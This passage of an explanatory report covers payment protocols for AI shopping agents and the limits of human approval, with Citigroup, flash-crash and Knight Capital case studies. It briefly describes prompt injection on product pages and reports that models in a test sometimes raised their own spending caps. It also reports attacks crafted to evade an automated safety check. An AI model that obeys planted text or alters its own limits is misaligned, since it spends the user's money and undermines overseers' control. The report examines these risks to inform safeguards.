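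The signature proves that whoever controls the wallet's key authorised this payment, but it doesn't identify the wallet's owner or show what she asked for. The surviving record is the blockchain transfer and the server's confirmation. According to a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, the confirmation carries a payment hash and a settlement reference. AP2's developers have published a sample purchase in which AP2's mandates record the authority to pay and x402 moves the money.

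### Card tokens for registered agents

Card networks already replace card numbers with tokens in many online purchases, and they have extended this to agents. When Mastercard launched its version, Agent Pay, it announced that agents must register and pass verification before using it. The agent then pays with an "agentic token". Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes controls on each transaction and a separate set of data on the buyer's intent, covering the basket, the spending limits and how long the permission lasts. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, a commercial guide, gives the example of a token that works for two hours, only at clothing shops and up to $200, and that the user can cancel from her bank's app.

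Mastercard has a similar product for businesses. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a Singapore pilot in which a business set what its agent could buy and how much it could spend, and the payment system enforced those rules at the moment of payment. In a separate live test, an agent bought a consumer a coffee and left a record of what the consumer had authorised.

Visa also relies on tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026). Its narrower Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant's server check that an agent is genuine but doesn't record what the buyer approved, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unofficial source.

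Registration helps only when agents use it. Mastercard is testing a score in the United States that estimates the probability that an AI agent started a transaction, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay*. Banks would have little use for such an estimate if every agent identified itself.

| | AP2 | x402 | Card-network token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The buyer, by approving limits that the agent drafts | Whoever funds the wallet, through its balance and any caps in the agent's code | The cardholder or business, using the controls that the network offers |
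| When a person acts | At checkout, or once in advance | When funding the wallet | When authorising the agent, and again if the bank asks |
| What record survives | Signed mandates, the merchant's signed checkout and receipts | A blockchain transfer and a settlement reference | The card transaction, the agent's identity and any data on the buyer's intent |
| Can the buyer reverse the payment? | Depends on the payment method underneath | No, but the seller can send a refund | She can dispute it with her bank, as with other card payments |

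### Why a cap in the prompt isn't enough

The granola maker could skip all of this by giving her agent her card number and writing "never spend more than $20 on a picture" in the brief. That would usually work, since the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested almost never broke a budget stated in their instructions. But a language model reads the brief together with everything else it comes across, including product pages written by strangers. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text there that is meant to change what the agent does, such as a false statement that its owner has approved a higher price.

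AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks. The AP2 documentation treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. If the open mandate sets a $20 limit, the wallet's software refuses a $21 payment, whatever a product page has led the agent to believe. The limit caps the damage from a bad decision, but a tricked agent can still spend $20 on a worthless picture.

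Different limits stop different losses. A merchant list keeps the agent away from fake shops, and a cap on each purchase keeps it from buying one very expensive picture. A $20 cap alone would still let it spend the whole $400 on twenty pictures. An open mandate in AP2 normally covers one purchase, and a buyer who wants more has to add a condition on repeat use and a total budget.

A total budget is harder to enforce than a cap on each payment because someone has to keep a running count. Suppose the granola maker allows $60 in all for pictures that cost $12 each. Five purchases use up the budget, and a wallet that has recorded all five will refuse a sixth. But if she has allowed two cards from different wallets, and each wallet counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $120. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, raises this general problem in a draft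 framework that was open for comment until 30 September 2026. The draft suggests that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared record that all the payment companies can consult, and proposes "Intent Services" to keep one.

AP2 also depends on the agent's own software to prevent overlapping purchases. An agent must not send out a second purchase under the same mandate until it has proof that a merchant or payment company rejected the first. Wallets and card networks may refuse overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't oblige them to. If they don't refuse, the only safeguard is the ordinary code that protects the agent's signing key.

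### Taking the permission back

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. AP2's specification recommends that a permission last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task. Without a short expiry, a permission can remain active after it is no longer needed. An app that someone connected to a shopping account weeks ago and has since forgotten may still be able to check out today.

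A user's ability to cancel a permission early depends on who holds the controls. The AP2 documentation recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, and leaves others to work out how to cancel them through a separate wallet or bank app. That is awkward if the user no longer trusts the agent. A card token avoids this problem if she can cancel it from her bank's app. With x402, she can move the remaining money out of the wallet if she still has access to the key. None of these steps undoes a payment that has already gone through.

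### What the signatures can't prove

If the mistaken chocolate-cake photograph costs $12, comes from an approved library and breaks none of the granola maker's conditions, every signature will be valid and every check will pass. The records will prove that she approved the conditions and that the purchase met them, but not that the conditions expressed what she meant. The agent drafted them, and she may have tapped "approve" without noticing what was missing.

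American Express has built this limitation into its plans. In October 2026 it published a framework in which the customer approves her instructions before the agent receives a payment credential. The framework accompanies a promise to cover some agent errors. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the cover may exclude purchases where the intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", such as a request for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Many ordinary requests are worded this way. The same article cites a survey in which 60% of respondents were concerned about an agent overspending and 58% about it buying the wrong item. Spending caps are much better at preventing overspending than wrong purchases.

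In the August Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's original words alongside the structured limits she approved, so that an investigator could see where the translation from words to limits went wrong. That would help in the case of the chocolate cake but not in that of Project Deal's duplicate snowboard, which no instruction had ruled out.

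Luitel's main example is a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing links the three. The shop saw a working login but not the restriction, which existed only in the prompt.

When an agent tries to buy something its user didn't approve, a shop that followed Google's AP2 would demand a mandate, which the user never signed. Fortune's headline therefore goes too far in claiming that the system is "no help" in such cases. But AP2 can't help when an agent uses a saved account at a shop that doesn't ask for mandates. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, banks and card networks don't routinely tell each other what a consumer authorised.

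Luitel criticizes AP2 for not settling who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone retrieves it later. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification places dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. The shopping agent and the merchant are the parties that can supply the Checkout Mandate, so a buyer who disputes a purchase may have to ask that merchant for the evidence. A note in the specification calls an automated way to fetch the mandate very useful but leaves the details for later.

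## When asking a person to approve is worth it

A signed mandate stops only the purchases that break its conditions. The chocolate-cake photograph breaks none of them, so a person has to look at it before the agent pays. Checking every purchase this way takes some of her attention, even though nothing is wrong with the great majority.

### A rule for when to ask

Let *p* be the chance that the granola maker doesn't want the deal her agent is about to make, and *L* her loss if it goes through. If the agent never asks, she loses *p* × *L* per purchase on average. If it asks, she catches an unwanted deal with probability *r*, so her average loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). She also pays *c*, the value of her attention plus any cost of the delay. Asking leaves her better off when it saves more than it costs:

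*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose the agent wants to order a $200 display stand for a trade fair, one such order in twenty is a mistake, the shop takes no returns, and the person asked to approve catches half the mistakes. Asking then saves 0.05 × $200 × 0.5 = $5 on average. If she takes 30 seconds to check and her time is worth $30 an hour, the check costs 25 cents, so the agent should ask. If she can return the stand for $15 in postage and trouble, the loss from a mistake, *L*, is only $15. The saving drops to about 38 cents, and asking is barely worthwhile.

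Asking is not worth it, however, for a five-cent weather forecast. With the same *p* and *r*, asking saves about an eighth of a cent, while even a five-second glance costs 4.2 cents. Asking would be worth it only if *p* × *r* were above 83%, and an agent that buys the wrong thing that often shouldn't be making purchases. A bad forecast can cost more than five cents if the agent relies on it to book a $100 outdoor advertisement on a rainy day, but then the agent should ask for approval of the advertisement.

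The $12 photograph is a close call. With the same odds and a 30-second check, asking saves 30 cents and costs 25. The rule also leaves out the good deals she turns down by mistake. The right picture is worth $8 more to her than its price, so if she wrongly refuses one good picture in a hundred, she loses another 7.6 cents on average, and the check costs more than it saves.

Her answer may also be useful for later purchases. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on the paper by Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild argues that an agent often misjudges what its principal wants because she hasn't worked it out herself. He thinks part of the agent's job may be to help her find out. If so, asking her about the first picture is worth more than asking about the thirtieth, because the answer can guide more purchases.

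### Approving 138 million payments

Chainalysis counted 138 million x402 payments. If a person had spent five seconds approving each one, the work would have taken about 192,000 hours, which is close to a hundred people working full time for a year. At $30 an hour, that would have cost $5.75 million, or about four cents a payment. The most common payment was between one and ten cents, so approving it would have cost roughly as much as the purchase itself.

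A reviewer would also catch very little in five seconds, which is enough time to read a price and press a button but not to judge whether a database query was the right one. A check that caught many mistakes would cost several times more.

Rothschild expects that agents will eventually open up markets in low-stakes, high-volume goods, such as small pieces of content sold to machines for less than a cent. He calls such markets infeasible with a human in the loop. He has no data on them, but the arithmetic supports his argument, since a five-second approval of a half-cent purchase costs about eight times the price.

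People can still approve small payments in bulk. If the granola maker takes 30 seconds to decide to put $5 in a wallet, and the agent spends it on a hundred five-cent queries, her attention costs a quarter of a cent per query. She is then setting a spending limit, and she sees none of the queries.

### Why reviewers catch less as requests multiply

The rule treats *r* as fixed, but *r* tends to fall as a person is asked to approve more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct measurement of this. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment with the programming agent Claude Code, which asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers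 refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a stake in the result. The testers knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and they had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own money would probably check more carefully. The testers who had seen 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall.

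Even so, the figures show how much the rule depends on *r*. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that one deal in twenty is unwanted and that a check costs 25 cents.

| Share of unwanted deals the reviewer catches | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|
| 50% (assumed above) | $10 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | $29 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $37 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | $100 |

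If only one deal in a hundred is unwanted, the last figure rises to $500.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, but this is weak evidence by itself because most requests are for harmless commands. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

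Something similar seems to happen when people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The size of the proposed changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually fine. The data cover approvals rather than missed errors, so they are consistent with a falling *r* but don't measure it.

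Psychologists call a related problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to overlook what it fails to flag. The commentary *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems the aid failed to report, while people without an aid missed 3%. The people with the aid had stopped checking the instruments for themselves because the aid usually did it.

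Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for failures. If the system rarely fails, that person gets little practice and has little reason to pay attention, so she is poorly prepared when it does fail. In terms of the rule, a better agent lowers *p*, which in turn lowers *r*. If an agent improves from one bad purchase in twenty to one in a hundred, approval loses at least four-fifths of its value, and probably more, since *r* falls too.

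Experienced users more often let agents run without approvals, but they still supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by their 750th session they do so in over 40%. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, where a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, also called being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop."

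Interruptions are a loose measure of vigilance, though. Anthropic classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Late corrections also work better in programming than in shopping. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' actions for outside customers were irreversible, whereas a person who interrupts a minute after an x402 payment is usually too late to stop it.

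### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake, after overriding one set of warnings and accepting a final confirmation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the bank and published what had happened.

That morning, a client asked Citigroup to sell a large number of futures on a world share index. To offset part of the bank's risk, the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a *basket*, a single instruction covering many stocks. The spreadsheet tool that could have helped build the basket was down, so at 08:54 the trader entered it directly into the order system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The system read this as 58 million units of the index, worth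 $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader did check the total, but only in one field. That field multiplied the quantity by the index's latest price, and because the price feed was also down, the field used −1 as the price. It showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen had the right total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the system let the trader continue without reading the rest. Of the 711, 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). One soft block should have shown the value of the whole basket, but it showed only a message that the figure was missing for lack of market data. The trader could have cancelled everything but chose to override the soft blocks.

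The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation and showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although this total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Seven more orders failed for technical reasons, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm meant to sell the shares gradually over the day. Automatic controls suspended most of the orders after selling had begun, but 42 orders worth $24.6 billion kept running. European share prices began to drop, and within five minutes one broad index was just over 4% below its previous close.

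People were also supposed to be monitoring these orders, but the team that normally did so was on leave and had handed over, six minutes before the error, to a desk that usually looked after clients' trades. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't raise them with anyone. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and were phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why it was falling. A second monitoring team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 09:31.

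By then the trader had already found the problem. At 09:07 they looked at a separate risk screen, expecting to see that the bank stood to gain from rising prices, and instead saw a large and growing bet against European shares. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

The rule clearly favored asking, because the possible loss was enormous and a check took seconds. The system asked twice, but *r* was close to zero. Both requests went to the trader who had made the mistake and had just seen a reassuring number. The first request buried the problem in hundreds of lines about individual stocks, and the PRA noted that the trader could click through the alerts "with ease".

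A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the order without anyone's attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion on the day of the incident. The FCA concluded that the incident wouldn't have occurred if London had used it too. The bank added one there eleven days after the incident.

Badly sorted alerts had caused trouble at the bank before. The PRA describes a client transfer in May 2018 for which Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split up the purchase and resubmitted part of it in time. But their screen didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, and they didn't see the alert about the sale until the closing auction had ended. The unmatched purchase moved the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

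### Asking less often

Approval can help only if the request reaches a person. A 2026 test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most models sometimes raised their own spending cap when they had access to the approval channel. The agent therefore must not have access to that channel, which is the purpose of AP2's trusted surface.

After that, the best way to keep *r* up is probably to ask fewer questions and choose them well. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases in a month, 900 at $5 and 100 at $200, and 2% of each kind are unwanted. That makes 18 small mistakes and two large ones, worth $490 in total. The table compares ways of asking the granola maker about these purchases. Each check costs 25 cents unless otherwise noted. The figures are invented for illustration.

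| When the agent asks | Checks in the month | Cost of her attention | Unwanted purchases she could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every purchase | 1,000 | $250 | 20 |
| Above a threshold of $100 | 100 | $25 | 2, worth $400 |
| By exception, if software flags 50 purchases and 16 are unwanted | 50 | $12.50 | 16 |
| By random sample, after payment | 50 | $12.50 | 1 on average |
| After a delay, with one list a day that takes five minutes to read | 30 lists | $75 | 20 |

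If she checks everything and catches only 5% of the mistakes, as the tired testers did, she spends $250 to save about $25.

**A threshold** is the simplest improvement and follows from the rule, since price is a rough stand-in for *L*. In the example, it is worthwhile if she catches more than one mistake in sixteen. Its weakness is that she never sees purchases below it. A seller who knows the threshold can price just under it, and an agent that needs $300 of advertising can buy it in three pieces without intending to evade her.

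**Approval by exception** relies on software to estimate *p*. About one in three of the requests she sees would be for an unwanted purchase, rather than one in fifty, so she has a reason to keep reading them. Claude Code's automated check works roughly this way. It lets routine actions through and blocks dangerous ones, and it returns to asking the user about each step after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the experiment with the testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the human testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had missed. It still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research designed to get past it.

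Software can recognise a command that deletes a database as dangerous more easily than it can recognise a photograph as off-brand, because it has to learn a person's taste from that person. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in a range of imagined situations, then built a model to predict their answers. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when limited to its most confident predictions. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%. They studied data sharing rather than payments, but a similar model could select which purchases to show the granola maker. It would still miss biases that she has never had a chance to correct, such as a preference for products in the top row.

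**Random samples** can't prevent unwanted purchases, because the money has already gone, but they give an estimate of *p*, while every other method relies on a guess. If *p* is 2%, a sample of 50 will contain no unwanted purchases about a third of the time. If *p* jumped to 20% after a change of model, the same size of sample would contain about ten, and she'd know something was wrong. Samples also include purchases that the software never flagged.

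**A delay** lets the purchase go through unless she objects in time. It works for a display stand she needs next week, but not for concert tickets that sell out in minutes or data the agent needs immediately. Silence also counts as consent, so if she stops reading the list, *r* is zero and nobody notices. Extra time helps only if it brings new information. Citigroup's trader discovered the error eleven minutes after placing the order because the sales were showing up on another screen. If the system had held the order for those eleven minutes instead, the trader might well have confirmed it again.

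The agent can also ask about a whole plan before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be requests for small changes, but people are evidently reading the plans. Asking about plans also fits how users divide the work. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of the decisions on how to do it, and each of their messages set off about ten actions by the agent. If the granola maker spends a minute on a campaign plan that leads to ten purchases, her attention costs five cents per purchase. The plan can't show her which pictures the agent will find, so she would still want to see the expensive or unusual ones.

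### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The article also says they must be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

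Most shopping and trading agents fall outside these duties. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, school admissions, policing and scoring people's creditworthiness, and the category also includes AI in the safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. A lender's AI that scores loan applicants is covered, but an agent that licenses photographs isn't. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

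Financial rules require approval at a different point. According to the FCA's summary of the rules that applied to Citigroup, a firm may deploy or substantially change a trading algorithm only if someone designated by senior management approves it, and only within preset trading limits. One person's approval can therefore cover millions of trades, and that person can take days to decide. Other staff must then monitor the trading as it happens.

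Neither set of rules guarantees that the person involved will catch much. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* adds that the requirement can also shift the blame to whoever clicked "confirm". Article 14 sets no minimum share of bad decisions that an overseer must catch. A firm could measure its own share the way Anthropic did, by occasionally putting a harmless fake among the real requests and counting how many people refuse it.

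## Supervising and stopping automated trading

After a firm approves a trading algorithm, its staff are "on the loop", meaning they have to watch it run and stop it if something goes wrong. The software can send thousands of orders while a person reads one alert. Two American failures, in 2010 and 2012, show what people can and can't do at that speed.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), starts its account with a very large sale of futures when traders were nervous.

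Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down that day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The group used an execution algorithm set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Choosing those settings was probably the most important human decision of the afternoon. The group had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

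The 9% rule was flawed because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines E-Mini trades by account for that day and the three days before. It classes the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could pass the fund's contracts along but couldn't absorb them. By 2:41 p.m. they had accumulated about 3,300 and were starting to sell.

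For 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders rapidly bought from and resold to one another, trading more than 27,000 contracts but adding only about 200 to their holdings. Under the fund's rule, that volume meant it had to sell another 2,430 contracts over the next minute, although hardly anyone new had bought. In four and a half minutes, the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5%. Standing offers to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

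At 2:45:28 the computers of CME, the exchange that runs E-Mini trading, stopped all trades in the contract for five seconds. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, this safeguard is meant to break chains of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If a chain would move the price more than six index points, roughly half a percent, trading pauses. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then reopens with an auction that sets a single starting price.

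The five-second pause required no decision from anyone at the exchange and was too short for most traders to react, but prices steadied and began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept running throughout. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterward, while prices were climbing. Since faster selling didn't prevent the recovery, the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered more than the sale alone.

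Individual shares went through a second crisis at about the same time. Many firms that quote share prices had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. In interviews with the CFTC and SEC, the firms said staff had wondered whether the prices were data errors, how much more risk they could take, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with positions they had meant to offset. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

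With those firms gone, some customers' orders to sell at any price were matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder bids as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Each firm's caution was reasonable, but together their withdrawals left the market open with almost no firms in it. CME's pause, by contrast, stopped and restarted trading for everyone at the same time.

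Researchers still dispute how much of the crash the fund's sale explains. The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm never sent orders designed to trade immediately, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were designed to do so. High-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large E-Mini orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty.

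### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty update to its own software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight was updating SMARS, the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held "Power Peg", code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg, and the old code would no longer stop after filling an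 order.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

At 9:30 seven of Knight's eight servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders for each of them long after they had been filled. In 45 minutes it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

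Senior staff saw the position growing from the market's opening. But their main monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't show account limits. The unexplained shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, and nothing connected that limit to the system sending the orders. Technicians searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated Power Peg there as well.

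Knight's staff were watching and tried to fix the problem, but the firm had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system and had no automatic limit that would have disconnected it. According to the SEC's order, a simple second check of the update could have caught the missed server. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

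### Limits that act before an order leaves

Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires controls that keep orders within preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates.

These checks must be automatic if any electronic system is involved in making the trade. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows manual checks only when people handle the whole order, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades in person.

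People decide how high to set the limits. The SEC's staff say this takes "reasonable business judgment", and that a broker should be ready to explain why it chose a figure and how it keeps it current. Customers can't raise their own limits, because only the broker may adjust them during the day. The broker's chief executive must also certify the controls every year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without noticing that a drafting error had left out the statement that the controls complied with the rule.

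*Market Access*, a publication by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes how some firms have handled these decisions badly. FINRA's examiners found missing limits on some trading venues and a lack of procedures for changing limits during the day. Without such procedures, a broker can raise a limit for one busy afternoon and forget to lower it again.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, a working firm-wide limit of, say, $300 million would have cut off the orders after about two minutes. By this rough calculation, Knight would have lost about $21 million if its losses grew in proportion to its positions.

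The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, contains the EU's main rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires limits on price, value, volume and repetition. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must shut it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A limit of this kind on SMARS could have stopped Power Peg. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

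### Watching, and switching off

Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor it in real time. The European Commission wants them to look for signs of disorderly trading across all the markets and products the firm trades. Alerts must appear within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, about $12 million of unwanted positions would have built up in that time, and another $148 million for every minute somebody took to decide what to do. Staff can also fail to act on alerts, as Citigroup's did in 2022, especially when the system is usually right.

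If they decide to act, they can use a kill switch. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on any or all trading venues (European Commission). The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so staff can stop one without stopping the rest. When a firm asked whether all this had to work from a single button, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, responded in *Kill functionality* (2017) by describing what the firm must be able to do in an emergency.

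A useful kill switch has to stop the algorithm as well as cancel its orders, because otherwise the algorithm can keep sending new ones. Even then, the switch can't undo completed trades. If someone at Knight had switched SMARS off after ten minutes, the firm would still have had roughly $1.5 billion of positions to unwind.

People have reasons to hesitate before using a kill switch. A firm that stops an algorithm that is working properly halfway through a trade can be left holding one side of it, and a market maker that withdraws may leave others without a buyer. Knight had automated the decision to stop for certain strategies in one trading group, shutting them down when their losses reached a limit, but not for SMARS, its order router.

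Exchanges also run controls that apply to everyone. The market-wide circuit breakers in force in 2010 did not trip during the flash crash. Afterward, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced it with *price bands*. For most large companies, exchanges now block trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A market-wide circuit breaker generally stops all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

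| Control | Who operates it | What software does alone | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order leaves | Broker or trading firm | Rejects the order | How high the limit is and when to change it |
| Limit on repeated runs (EU) | Trading firm | Stops the strategy | Whether to turn it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader in charge and a risk team | Raises alerts | Whether something is wrong and what to do |
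| Kill switch | Trading firm | Cancels orders once someone uses it | When to use it |
| Price bands | Exchange | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses the share | The width of the band, in advance |
| Circuit breaker | Exchange | Pauses the whole market | The thresholds, in advance, and whether to trade again afterward |

### Do halts calm a market?

The recovery after the E-Mini pause is the best-known evidence in favour of halts, though it is a single case and prices might have turned anyway. The CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause gives firms time to reassess their strategies and gives algorithms time to reset. A 15-minute halt is long enough for staff to check whether a price is an error, read the news, call clients and change an algorithm's limits, but in a five-second pause software does nearly all the adjusting. Kirilenko and colleagues still recommended short pauses if a coordinated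 reopening follows, because traders then have to offer prices together and can't gain by racing to trade first.

Critics worry about the *magnet effect*, in which the expectation of a halt pushes prices toward the level that triggers it. If investors expect the market to close once it has fallen 7%, someone who needs cash today has a reason to sell at 6%. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this in a theoretical paper in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, models a market in which the mere presence of a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so the breaker becomes more likely to trip.

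China's experience in January 2016 fits these predictions. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of use. It hit both again on 7 January, reaching 7% within minutes of the reopening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the episode doesn't show how much the rule contributed to the falls.

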